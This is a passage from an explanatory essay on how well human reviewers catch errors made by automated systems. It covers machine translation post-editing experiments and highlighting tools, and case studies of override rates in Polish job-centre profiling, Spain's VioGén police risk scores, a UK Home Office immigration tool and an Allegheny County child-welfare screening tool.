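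Highlighting an error doesn't ensure that editors will correct it. The uncertainty method highlighted every planted error, but editors left four in ten uncorrected. In one abstract, the English text reported no significant differences between groups of patients, while the altered translation reported significant differences. Three of the six editors without highlights corrected this error, compared with two of the six who had uncertainty highlights, even though it was highlighted in both languages.

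No tool did best on major errors in both languages. Italian editors left far fewer with the near-ideal highlights than without any, but Dutch editors left more. Editors with the uncertainty highlights left the fewest major errors in Dutch and the most in Italian, where they changed more than twice as much text as the group without highlights but left twice as many major errors. Each group had three editors, so one unusually careful or careless person could produce such differences. Other professionals rated overall quality from 0 to 100, and their scores rose substantially after editing in every group, with little difference between groups.

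Most editors said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which doesn't match the results for the planted errors. Some called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one editor was positive about even the near-ideal highlights, saying they made the work faster and easier. If an organisation asked its reviewers whether to keep such a tool, it might well drop one that helps them find errors.

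### What happens to the text without highlights

A tool that highlights some errors can make a reviewer check the rest of the text less carefully. Checking the highlighted words leaves less time for the others. The reviewer may also take the lack of a highlight as a sign that a sentence is fine, which is the omission form of automation bias. And if the tool works well, the sentences it doesn't highlight do contain fewer errors, so reading them carefully turns up fewer.

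Suppose a translation has 1,000 sentences, 50 of which contain an error. A tool flags 100 sentences, including 35 of those 50. Without the tool, the reviewer catches 60% of errors wherever they are. With it, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in flagged sentences. The total number of errors caught then depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the other 900 sentences, which contain the remaining 15.

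| How the reviewer works | Caught in the 100 flagged sentences | Caught in the other 900 | Overall catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 21 | 9 | 60% |
| With the tool, reading the rest as carefully as before | 28 | 9 | 74% |
| With the tool, skimming the rest and catching 20% | 28 | 3 | 62% |
| With the tool, skipping the rest | 28 | 0 | 56% |

In general, let h be the share of errors that the tool flags, c the reviewer's catch rate without the tool, c₁ the catch rate for flagged errors and c₂ the catch rate for the others. The tool raises the overall catch rate if

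h·c₁ + (1−h)·c₂ > c

In the example, the tool helps overall only if c₂, the share of unhighlighted errors that reviewers catch, is above about 13%. The threshold falls to about 7% with catch rates like those in the translation experiment, which were 44% without highlights and 60% for highlighted errors. A tool that finds 70% of errors can therefore help even if reviewers check the rest of the text much less carefully, but not if they read only what it highlights.

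Skipping the unflagged sentences can leave fewer errors overall if the reviewer sometimes introduces errors into correct sentences. At the 2% false override rate used earlier, the reviewer without the tool leaves 39 errors. The reviewer who checks only flagged sentences corrects 28 errors and adds about one, which leaves 23. But this reviewer never sees the 15 errors that the tool missed, and one of them could be a wrong dose.

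Sarti and colleagues' data contain only hints about whether highlights made editors less vigilant. XCOMET failed to highlight three of the planted errors in either language. All six editors without highlights corrected one of these, an unwarranted addition, but only half of those with XCOMET's highlights did. The other two were wrong acronyms, which editors with XCOMET's highlights corrected more often than editors without any (33% against 17%, and 25% against 0%). Depending on the language and the tool, about half to four-fifths of the text that editors changed was outside the highlights, so they were still reading the unhighlighted text. Some said they had noticed unhighlighted errors and had gone back to checking every sentence. With a more accurate tool, editors would notice fewer such errors and might become less careful.

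### How the text appears on the screen

The layout of a text can affect which errors a translator finds. Translation software usually splits a document into sentences and shows each one beside its translation in a two-column table. The interface in Sarti and colleagues' experiment also used two columns.

Samuel Läubli and colleagues ran controlled tests of how the layout of translation software affects translators' speed and accuracy. Translators found errors within a sentence faster when the software showed the text sentence by sentence than when it showed continuous text. They also copied text faster with the original above the translation than with the two side by side. When revising a translation, however, they appeared to be fastest and most accurate with continuous text.

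A likely reason is that some errors are visible only when sentences are read together. If a report introduces a female patient and the translation uses "he" for her two sentences later, each sentence may look correct in its own row. A translator could check numbers and negations row by row, then read the whole text for consistency, but a tight deadline may not leave time for the second reading.

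## What happens when reviewers cannot safely overrule the system?

A reviewer who spots an error still has to act on it. Officials who check government software often have formal power to override it, meaning that the rules allow it and the program has a button for it. They have usable power only if they can press that button without facing consequences that would deter most people. A quota, an extra form or the fear of blame can remove that usable power even though the rules and the button stay the same.

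### The price of disagreeing

Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's own view, that an output is wrong. Accepting a wrong output costs the reviewer A, which may be blame or a bad conscience. Overriding a correct output costs L. Each override also costs e in extra effort, such as filling in a form or persuading a supervisor. A reviewer who weighs only these costs will override when

q·A > (1−q)·L + e

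or, rearranged, when q > (L + e)/(A + L).

Suppose the penalty for accepting a wrong output (A) and the penalty for overriding a correct one (L) are both 10, and overriding takes no extra effort. The reviewer then overrides whenever an error is more likely than not. If overriding requires filling in a form, and that effort counts as 5 on the same scale, the reviewer overrides only when the probability of an error is above 75%. If managers also forgive people who followed the system, A may drop to 4, which raises the threshold to 107%. No probability is that high, so the reviewer accepts the output even when certain that it is wrong.

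The numbers are invented, and many reviewers care about the person affected, which raises A. But the reviewer has the same formal authority in all three cases. Like the form, a target for speed or for agreement with the system raises e. The monthly scorecards that showed Cigna's doctors how fast they had cleared cases may have had this effect.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's local job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their "employment potential". It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. About a third of people were placed in the lowest group, which excluded them from most of the help the centres offered. They had no right to appeal, and some didn't know they had been profiled.

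Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes a program whose results were only advisory. The counsellor who conducted the interview could change a result, but had to type a justification, which took time and which the labour ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to ministry data, counsellors changed 0.58% of results. About half of the counsellors never changed any.

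The ministry had no direct authority over how job centres distributed help, because the centres belonged to local government. It could still influence them by proposing laws and supplying their software (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). The ministry therefore could not directly instruct the staff who received the green warning.

Counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 each handled an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the researcher Jędrzej Niklas attributes the rarity of overrides mostly to this lack of time, but also to fear of repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) writes in *How Context Matters* that policies, workplaces,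 technology and professional factors all shaped how staff oversaw the program.

Counsellors rarely changed results even though many job centres disliked the program. In a government evaluation that Niklas cites, 44% of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, later examined the algorithm, which the ministry had released after losing a court case. They found unreliable data, a misapplied statistical model and a formula that its designers had fitted to assumptions made in advance. The government withdrew the program after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided which personal data it used.

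The 0.58% figure leaves out some of the counsellors' influence, because they also chose which answers to enter. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless clients whose only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the score. A counsellor could therefore shape a result before the program produced it, without leaving an override in the records. This discretion could help or harm clients, who couldn't correct a wrong answer because they didn't see what the counsellor had ticked.

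### What an override rate can prove

An override rate can't show how many errors reviewers caught, but it does set an upper limit. Let o be the override rate, with p and c again standing for the error rate and the catch rate. Every caught error is also an override, so p·c can't exceed o, and therefore

c ≤ o/p

For the same reason, the share of outputs still wrong after review is at least p − o. The table applies both limits to the Polish override rate of 0.58%, using assumed error rates.

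| Assumed error rate | Highest possible catch rate | Fewest errors left per 1,000 results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 58% | 4 |
| 5% | 12% | 44 |
| 10% | 5.8% | 94 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 194 |

If the program was wrong one time in ten, counsellors missed at least 94% of its errors. If it was wrong one time in 200, they could have caught every error while overriding it just as rarely. Such accuracy seems very unlikely given the faults that Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found. But the true error rate would be hard to establish, because they also found that the designers had defined the program's main variable badly, which makes it unclear what a correct result would have been.

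The real catch rate was probably below the limit, which counsellors would have reached only if every override had corrected an error. Under their training materials, they could change a result when a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. Some of the overrides in the 0.58% may therefore have penalised people the counsellors distrusted.

The limit is useful only when overrides are rarer than errors. Sele and Chugunova's participants changed 63% of recommendations without singling out the worst ones, yet the limit on their catch rate would be 100% at any error rate up to 63%.

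Researchers can ask reviewers whether they miss errors or notice them and keep quiet. In 2019, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one staff member at each of 190 job centres what they did when a result looked wrong. Only 18% always corrected it, 40% mostly did, 9% did so half the time, 24% mostly left it alone and 9% never corrected it. So a third usually let a result stand that they thought was wrong.

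The survey also suggests that reluctance to overrule the system wasn't the main reason for the 0.58% override rate. If counsellors who "mostly" corrected results that looked wrong did so three times in four, and those who "mostly left it" corrected one in four, the average respondent corrected nearly 60% of them. Had counsellors behaved that way from the start, a 0.58% override rate would mean that only about 1% of results looked wrong to them. In five-minute interviews, they may not have noticed most of the other wrong results. This is a rough estimate, because people may describe themselves as bolder than they were, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think that corrections probably became more common after the first months.

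### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported abuse by a partner or former partner will be abused again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions after interviewing her and looking at other evidence, and the software rates her risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Women with high scores may get police patrols near their home, and those with extreme scores may get round-the-clock protection. Women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls.

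According to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), the police train officers to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, but officials say officers accept it about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the same figure and traces it to a 2014 publication, so it may be an old number that people keep repeating.

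Under the formula, officers who override 5% of scores can catch at most half of the wrong ones if one score in ten is wrong, but could catch all of them if one in twenty is. The 5% rate is therefore much weaker evidence than the Polish figure, and the matching 95% acceptance rate has at least two possible explanations. Eticas takes it as a sign that officers defer to the system, and cites a suggestion that they question scores less when they have more work. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, is more favourable. He told ABC News that officers with a lot of experience with the tool tend to trust its results, and that it reduces the bias in their own judgments.

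The outcomes don't settle the matter either. According to Spain's interior ministry, about 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% of those with a low score later reported further harm. These aren't error rates, because some women at low risk will suffer further abuse even if every score is a fair estimate. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women killed after an assessment and found that 55 (56%) had negligible or low scores. Among women with active cases in 2024, 83% had scores indicating little risk. Women with low scores thus seem to have been less likely to be killed than women with higher ones, but there were so many of them that they made up more than half of the deaths. The comparison is loose because the deaths go back to 2010.

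The ministry objects that some of these killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It credits VioGén with helping to reduce violence and points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. Other changes in policing or the law could also have contributed to that fall.

An officer can improve on the score only with information missing from the answers. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid reported that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. A police report noted that she had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours, who had heard her screams, told The New York Times that the police never interviewed them. The officer had the authority to raise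 the score but hadn't gathered the information that might have justified it.

Raising a score also creates work for other officers. The military police in Seville receive about 20 new cases a day, and their commander on gender violence says protecting every victim would be impossible. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. An officer who raises one woman's score may be taking patrols away from another woman, which is a reason to hesitate even if no manager has set a target.

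Judges can act as a second check when they decide on restraining orders. But when Stefany González Escarraman asked for one in 2016, the judge refused, citing her negligible VioGén score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. A second reviewer who relies on the first reviewer's score is likely to repeat any mistakes in it. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025 after questions about its effectiveness.

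### Explaining only the rejections

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that describe recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and cases in the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials must explain their decision when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one.

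In the formula, this requirement raises e for every override. It also means that a Home Office manager can read in the records why officials rejected certain recommendations, but can't tell whether an official who accepted one had read the file. Privacy International quotes lawyers for people in immigration cases who say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons.

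The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. A member of staff considers each recommendation, and there are no targets for how many to accept or reject. This is compatible with Privacy International's account, because a reviewer with a free choice and no quota can still find one answer quicker to give than the other. Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International sent the ICO a 94-page complaint about IPIC and a second Home Office tool in August 2025.

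The training materials are good evidence that the design favours agreement, but they don't show how many wrong recommendations officials accept. To find that out, someone would have to check a sample of accepted cases against the full files.

### Call screeners who departed from wrong scores

Green surveyed oversight policies and concluded from the research he reviewed that people can't reliably do what those policies expect. The best opposing evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault created a natural experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined 11,802 reports of possible abuse or neglect from January 2015 to December 2017.

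The hotline's call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. From August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gave them a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimated how likely each child was to be reported again, and another estimated how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home. The worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

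The fault sometimes made the tool read information about a family's past as zero when it wasn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Most of the scores the workers saw were correct or close, but some were far too low and others too high.

| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
| --- | --- |
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
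| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

Among reports with similar displayed scores, workers were about twice as likely to send a report for investigation when the tool had underestimated the risk, so they were not simply following the score. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated when the displayed score was far too low as when it was correct. The later investigations supported these choices. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

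Workers were worse at recognising scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They closed 43% of the reports with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with 34% of all reports with that label. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers corrected for overestimates. Even for underestimates, the rates of 60% and 30% correspond to a d′ of only about 0.8, roughly half that of the weaker reviewer in the earlier example. Many of the errors were small, though, which made them harder to notice and less important.

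The workers had several advantages over the Polish counsellors. They had heard the call, and they had the access and time to look up the family's records in the county's data system, where the information the tool misread was still correct. They had made these decisions for years without a score, and the county told them to treat the score as one consideration among several. Overriding a mandatory label took extra effort, but workers did it in a third of cases, so supervisors must have approved often. Reviewers who need approval to overrule a system can still have usable power if they have a realistic chance of getting that approval.

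Resources may also have made it easier for county workers to overrule the tool. The county investigates as many reports as its resources allow, and the share it investigates stayed at around 45% after the tool arrived. A worker who closed a high-scoring report freed an investigator for another family, whereas a Spanish officer who raises a score takes up staff time that could go to other cases.

The workers could have departed from a wrong score without realising it was wrong. They may have formed their own view from the call and the records, and given the score limited weight. Before the tool existed, they already investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. So they did take the score into account, but their own judgment was already related to the real risk. Like the doctors with the failing heart sound AI, they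 could correct individual errors without recognising that the system was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had shown the information behind its scores.

The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions made the difference. It also can't show whether workers who have never screened calls without the tool would do as well. But its results, which come from real reports about children, do rule out the claim that reviewers at work always defer to a score.

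### When overrides make decisions worse

Making overrides easier would not improve every system, because reviewers can use their authority badly. Judges in American bail hearings, for example, are free to depart from the risk scores they receive. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky bail decisions, which found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants widened after judges began receiving scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores more closely, which widened the gap further.

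A single override rate would hide racial differences in how judges overrule a risk score. Suppose a score rates 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants as low risk, but judges detain 200 of the black defendants and 100 of the white defendants anyway. The overall override rate is 15%, which might look like healthy independence, but the rate is 20% for black defendants and 10% for white defendants. If the scores were equally accurate for both groups, the judges have created a difference that wasn't in the scores, but if the scores understated the risk for black defendants, the overrides could be corrections. To tell which, a researcher also has to know what the defendants would have done if released, which is hard to find out for those who were detained.

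Reviewers may also correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland, where clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low. The Allegheny call workers, by contrast, were better at spotting scores that were too low. Reviewers in both places had real power to disagree, yet they left one kind of error largely uncorrected.

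## How many machine translation errors do post-editors catch?

In controlled experiments, post-editors who could see the original text have corrected about 40% to 80% of the machine's errors. They are good at fixing obvious errors, such as untranslated words, but worse at noticing when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

One such sentence, from an English summary of medical research, concerned the lack of evidence on how best to disclose a diagnosis of schizophrenia to the patient. Google's Croatian translation used a verb for "disclose" that here means "discover". The Croatian sentence is grammatical and sounds sensible, but it is about detecting the illness. Pavlović and Antunović (2021), in *Towards acquiring post-editing abilities through research-informed practical tasks*, gave the translation to students at the University of Zagreb. Among those who had the English text beside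 it, 48% overlooked the error in the first ten minutes. Even with as much time as they wanted, 14% left it unchanged.

Researchers can compare the edited text with the machine translation to see what happened to each error. Keystroke logs and eye trackers help them distinguish errors the editor never noticed from errors the editor noticed but couldn't fix.

Deciding what counts as an error takes judgment. In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) each rated the same Finnish sentences for correct meaning and correct language. Their first ratings matched for only 65% to 70% of the sentences, and they settled the rest by discussion. Catch rates in these experiments therefore depend partly on how strictly the researchers judged errors.

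### Fewer errors, but harder ones

Until about 2016, most machine translation was statistical. It assembled sentences from phrases in large collections of existing translations, and the result was often clumsy. Neural systems then made the output much more fluent. *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) tested whether this made post-editing easier.

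In an experiment published in 2014, 43 Japanese students corrected a statistical translation of a 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. Yamada later gave 28 similar students a neural translation of the same passage, which Google's system produced in June 2017. These students had a week to do the work at home, so they weren't short of time. The table counts only major errors.

| | Statistical translation | Neural translation |
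| --- | --- | --- |
| Major errors before editing | 31 | 10 |
| Corrected by the average student | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Left by the average student | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Catch rate | 77.7% | 68% |

Fewer than half as many major errors survived with the neural system, so readers were better off. But the students caught a smaller share of its errors and didn't find the work significantly easier. Yamada's explanation is that the statistical system left words untranslated and mangled the grammar, which people spot quickly, while the neural system's errors were mostly plausible mistranslations, more like the students' own errors.

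A catch rate can fall when a larger share of the errors are hard, even if the editors are just as good as before. Suppose the statistical translation had 20 easy errors, of which students caught 90%, and 11 hard ones, of which they caught 55%. They would have caught about 78% overall. If the neural translation had 4 easy errors and 6 hard ones, the same students would have caught 69%. The split is invented, but it reproduces the measured rates fairly closely without assuming any change in skill or effort.

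The difference between the two rates may also be due to chance. Yamada describes it in the conclusion as not significant, and with only ten errors in one text, a single difficult sentence can shift the result a lot. One sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors the students missed. It described how Gil Amelio, then the head of Apple, "turned to" NeXT Computer after Apple had failed to deliver its own operating system. In the Japanese version he "moved to" NeXT, as if he had changed jobs. Students edited this sentence less than average, so most of them probably never noticed the problem.

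The students did notice something wrong in a sentence crediting Jobs as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, where the system had translated the credit as "became a member". Some changed it to "invested money", a guess that fits what people know about Jobs but not what the English means. They needed better English to correct this sentence, while closer attention might have helped with the one about Amelio.

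### What professionals miss

Professional translators also leave many errors uncorrected, depending on the type. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) tested European Commission translators working from English into German. The researchers first identified the kinds of error the Commission's own neural system made, then gave the translators sentences containing three of those kinds, along with correct sentences for comparison. The translators had to produce text fit for publication, without dictionaries or other resources.

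| Type of error | Example | Errors corrected | Correct words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong term | "Breaks" in the working day translated as "fractures" | 74% | 12% |
| Wrong function word | The wrong preposition in "on the proposal of" | 43% | 17% |
| Wrong register | A word for "implementation" at the wrong level of formality | 18% | 18% |
| All three | | 38.5% | 16% |

The translators corrected 38.5% of all errors, but 59% of those that did not concern register. Half of the errors concerned register, and the translators changed these supposedly wrong words no more often than they changed correct ones. They may not have been able to see the difference, or they may not have agreed that it mattered.

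The translators' sensitivity (d′) works out at about 1.8 for wrong terms and 0.8 for function words. They were better at detecting the errors that matter more for meaning, but they still left a quarter of the wrong terms in place, even though they were experienced staff at an institution with very high standards. The last column isn't a false override rate, because a translator who changes a correct word may replace it with another correct one.

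Translators looked longer at errors they later corrected than at correct words, even on the first look. People therefore seem to start recognizing the errors they catch almost immediately.

Experience affects how well post-editors catch errors. Schaeffer (2022), in *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, gave the same material to 30 students and found that they differed from the professionals in how they recognised and corrected errors. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, compared ten experienced translators with ten novices who edited machine translations of two short texts from English into Greek, with no time limit. The experienced translators properly corrected about 26 of 40 errors per text (65%), while the novices corrected 17 of 39 (44%).

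The novices weren't careless; they spent 8.8 minutes on each text, compared with 7.2 for the experienced group, and looked at the screen for longer. An employer who judged diligence by time spent would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The experiment relied on one person to judge the edits. It also can't separate skill in translation from practice in post-editing, because nine of the ten experienced translators had done post-editing before and none of the novices had.

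Knowing the subject may matter as much as knowing how to translate. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) used abstracts of language technology papers that three commercial neural systems had translated from English into French. Sixteen specialists in language technology and four people with a background in translation or linguistics edited some of the translations. On the 24 that both groups edited, the specialists properly corrected 72% of the errors and the other group 54%.

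The specialists had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had encouraged them to edit translations of papers they had written themselves and so already understood. Even so, they were more likely than the translators to leave something out or translate too literally, while the translators had more trouble with technical terms. Each group was therefore better at catching errors the other tended to miss.

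### More time, and the original text

The Zagreb experiment measured how time and access to the original affected the editing of the same text. Pavlović and Antunović analysed the work of 44 students who edited a 253-word translation in three stages, lasting 10, 12 and 12 minutes. One group had the English text throughout, while the other received it only for the last stage. The researchers identified 41 errors that both considered indisputable.

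Students had found 39% of the errors after 10 minutes, 60% after 22 minutes and 70% by the end. The search model from the discussion of time limits fits all three figures to within a percentage point, with a maximum of 76% and a τ of 14 minutes for the whole text. Three results can't prove much about a curve with two adjustable numbers, but we would expect this pattern if students found the easy errors first and would have missed about a quarter of the errors however long they worked.

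The real catch rate was lower than 70%, for two reasons. Pavlović and Antunović counted an error as found if a student tried to edit it, but about 12% of those attempts failed or only partly worked, so the students fully corrected about 62% of the errors. They also compiled their list of errors from the students' edits, so an error that all 44 students overlooked would not be on it.

Students found a similar share of the errors in the first 22 minutes with access to the original text (58%) and without it (60%), but access affected which errors they found.

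| | Errors of meaning found | Other errors found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the original, after 22 minutes | 62% | 55% |
| Without the original, after 22 minutes | 50% | 67% |
| With the original throughout, at the end | 72% | 64% |
| With the original only in the last stage, at the end | 69% | 71% |

Students who had only the Croatian text found more mistakes in grammar and phrasing, probably because they could read it closely without dividing their attention between two texts. But the extra errors they missed without the English were the ones that could mislead a patient, and a manager who only counted corrections would have seen no reason to provide the original. The group that got the English late mostly caught up, which suggests that reading the translation alone and then comparing it with the original may work about as well as comparing them from the start. The experiment was too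 small to settle which order is best.

Some organisations have people edit a translation without the original, for instance when volunteers don't know the source language. Koponen and Salmi tested this with 48 Finnish students and two English news articles translated by a statistical system and an older rule-based one. Of the sentences the students edited, 49.8% ended up with the correct meaning.

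That figure overstates the catch rate, because some of those sentences already had the right meaning and the figure excludes sentences that students gave up on as unintelligible. Students corrected the meaning of about 28% of all the sentences whose meaning was wrong. They also changed the meaning of 60 sentences from correct to wrong, which is 22% of the correct sentences they edited. Editing still helped on balance, raising the share of sentences with the right meaning from roughly a quarter to 40%.

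The worst errors were those that readers couldn't see in the translation. One sentence reported that people don't call much more even when they get unlimited cheap or free calls. The rule-based system kept only that something doesn't increase "even when people are called". None of the 12 students who saw this recovered the meaning. Several tried to repair the obvious gap at the end of the sentence, but nobody changed the part about people being called, because it looked fine. In the other article, "a decade and a half" became "quite a decade", and none of 11 students guessed that five years were missing.

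Current systems translate far better than the ones in this experiment, so the percentages are out of date. But the difficulty remains for any editor who doesn't have the original or doesn't check it. More fluent output may make it worse, because editors have less reason to suspect an omission when a sentence reads smoothly.

### Changes that nobody needed

Post-editors also change text that was already right. In the Zagreb experiment, Pavlović and Antunović judged 841 of the students' 2,123 edits unnecessary. Of those, 68% made the text neither better nor worse, and 19% improved it even though it was already acceptable. Another 10% replaced wording with something worse, and 3% introduced an error. Some students replaced a good word with a synonym and forgot to adjust the grammar around it. Others distrusted a correct medical term because they had no dictionary to check it with.

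On average, each student introduced fewer than one new error and corrected about 26. Most unnecessary edits therefore waste time rather than add errors, and lost time matters to a translator with a deadline.

Students who made more unnecessary stylistic changes tended to miss fewer errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.32). Stasimioti and Sosoni found a similar pattern between groups, with experienced translators making about eight redundant edits per text and novices about four. Signal detection theory would predict both results if some editors need less evidence than others before they change something. Telling such editors to change less would save time, but they might also leave more errors uncorrected.

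### Edited text is better than raw output

Post-edited texts had fewer errors than the raw machine translation in every experiment that counted both corrections and new errors introduced by post-editors. The table shows averages per text, except for Minder and colleagues, whose figures are totals for 24 translations. Errors left include failed corrections and new errors.

| Editors | Errors before | Properly corrected | New errors | Errors left | Reduction |
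| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students (Pavlović and Antunović) | 41 | About 26 | About 1 | About 16 | 61% |
| Experienced translators (Stasimioti and Sosoni) | 40 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 58% |
| Novice translators (Stasimioti and Sosoni) | 39 | 17 | 4 | 26 | 33% |
| Subject specialists (Minder and colleagues) | 353 | 255 | 33 | 131 | 63% |
| Translators and linguists (Minder and colleagues) | 358 | 194 | 26 | 190 | 47% |

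All of these groups improved on the machine, unlike the doctors and radiologists who made a good system's results worse. One reason is that the raw translations contained so many errors that, by the earlier inequality, even an editor who spoils a few correct phrases does more good than harm. Another is that the post-editors had the original text, whereas people predicting a student's exam result, for example, had no more information than the model.

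The remaining 16 errors in 253 words, or about one every 16 words, are still too many for most publications. Many, but not all, would be slips of grammar or spelling. In Sarti and colleagues' study, professionals working without highlights corrected only 44% of planted critical errors, such as a deleted "no".

Simple error counts also give every error the same weight, so Minder and colleagues calculated a quality score that subtracts more points for serious errors. The raw translations scored 61.7, compared with 87.2 after the specialists edited them and 77.9 after the translators did. COMET, a widely used program that scores translations automatically, showed almost no improvement, less than one point for either group. A company that judged its post-editors by such a program might conclude that they added nothing.

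A second editor won't necessarily catch what the first one missed, because editors tend to miss the same things. If two people each caught 65% of errors independently, only about 12% would get past both. But most of Yamada's students overlooked the sentence about Amelio, so a second student would probably have overlooked it too. At the European Commission, a reviser checks the text after the post-editor, and an example from Vardaro and colleagues shows how this can help. The machine translated "interest", in the sense of relevance, as interest on a loan. The post-editor replaced this with a more literal but still unsuitable word, and the reviser changed it to "relevance".

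### When a language model writes the draft

Large language models have since become common translation tools, and their output tends to be more fluent and less literal than that of earlier neural systems. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation* (Mihalache and Varela Salinas, 2026), 20 Spanish undergraduates edited ChatGPT-4.5's translation of a 127-word German news item about inflation. They had 45 minutes and could use dictionaries and Spanish economic articles.

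The researchers recorded 132 instances of interest. About 67 involved an error by ChatGPT, 28 were errors that students had introduced, and 37 were acceptable changes to acceptable text. Terminology caused the most trouble. These counts don't give a catch rate, because they don't separate the errors that students fixed from those they left. They suggest that new errors matter more when the draft is good, since students introduced roughly one for every two or three of ChatGPT's errors, compared with about one for every 12 in Minder and colleagues' experiment. The two studies counted errors differently, so the comparison is rough.

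The averages also don't show how much the students differed. All 132 instances came from 12 of them. The researchers found nothing to criticise in the work of the other eight, whose changes they judged correct and necessary. The students' German was mostly at a lower intermediate level, well below what a professional needs, so the study is weak evidence of how professionals would handle the same draft.

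### When a language model edits the draft first

Some translation companies now have a language model correct the machine's draft before any person sees it. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, evaluated such a system at their own company, Welocalize, on translations from English into ten languages. The model received the draft, a style guide and examples of earlier human-reviewed translations. Sixty professional translators marked errors in a sample of 6,618 segments (mostly sentences or shorter pieces of text) without knowing which system had produced each version.

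When the model edited Google Translate's output, the translators marked about 23% fewer errors than in the unedited output, and 32% fewer major or critical ones. This step needs no human time, but the gains were smaller than those human editors made in the earlier experiments. Part of the improvement may come from the style guides and examples that the model had and Google Translate didn't. Welocalize also sells the system, and independent testers might have chosen different texts or competitors.

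The company's usual production set-up, which also draws on a translation memory, did less well. A translation memory stores past translations and reuses those that partly match the new text. After the model's edits, this version had fewer errors overall than Google Translate but slightly more major and critical ones. Partial matches made up 19% of the segments but contained 33% of the severe errors. A stored sentence may differ from the new one only in a number or a "not", and a model might easily miss the difference because the stored sentence reads well. Nunziatini and Speroni themselves suggest only that the model preserves or amplifies problems in unreliable drafts.

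Severe errors were most common in texts about medical devices, where the translators marked an average of 22 major or critical errors per 100 segments even in the better set-up.

Nunziatini and Speroni didn't measure how many of the remaining errors a human editor would catch, and how useful the extra step is depends on that number. An editor who catches 70% of 100 errors leaves 30. If a model first removes 23 errors, the editor has to catch at least 61% of the other 77 to leave no more than 30. The catch rate might well fall, because the model may remove the errors that are easiest for people to catch and because people miss more errors when errors are rarer. But in Yamada's comparison, it fell by only about 10 percentage points when the number of major errors dropped by two-thirds. A drop that large seems unlikely when a model removes only 23% of errors, so the extra step probably helps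 overall, as long as the company doesn't use it as a reason to give the editor less time.

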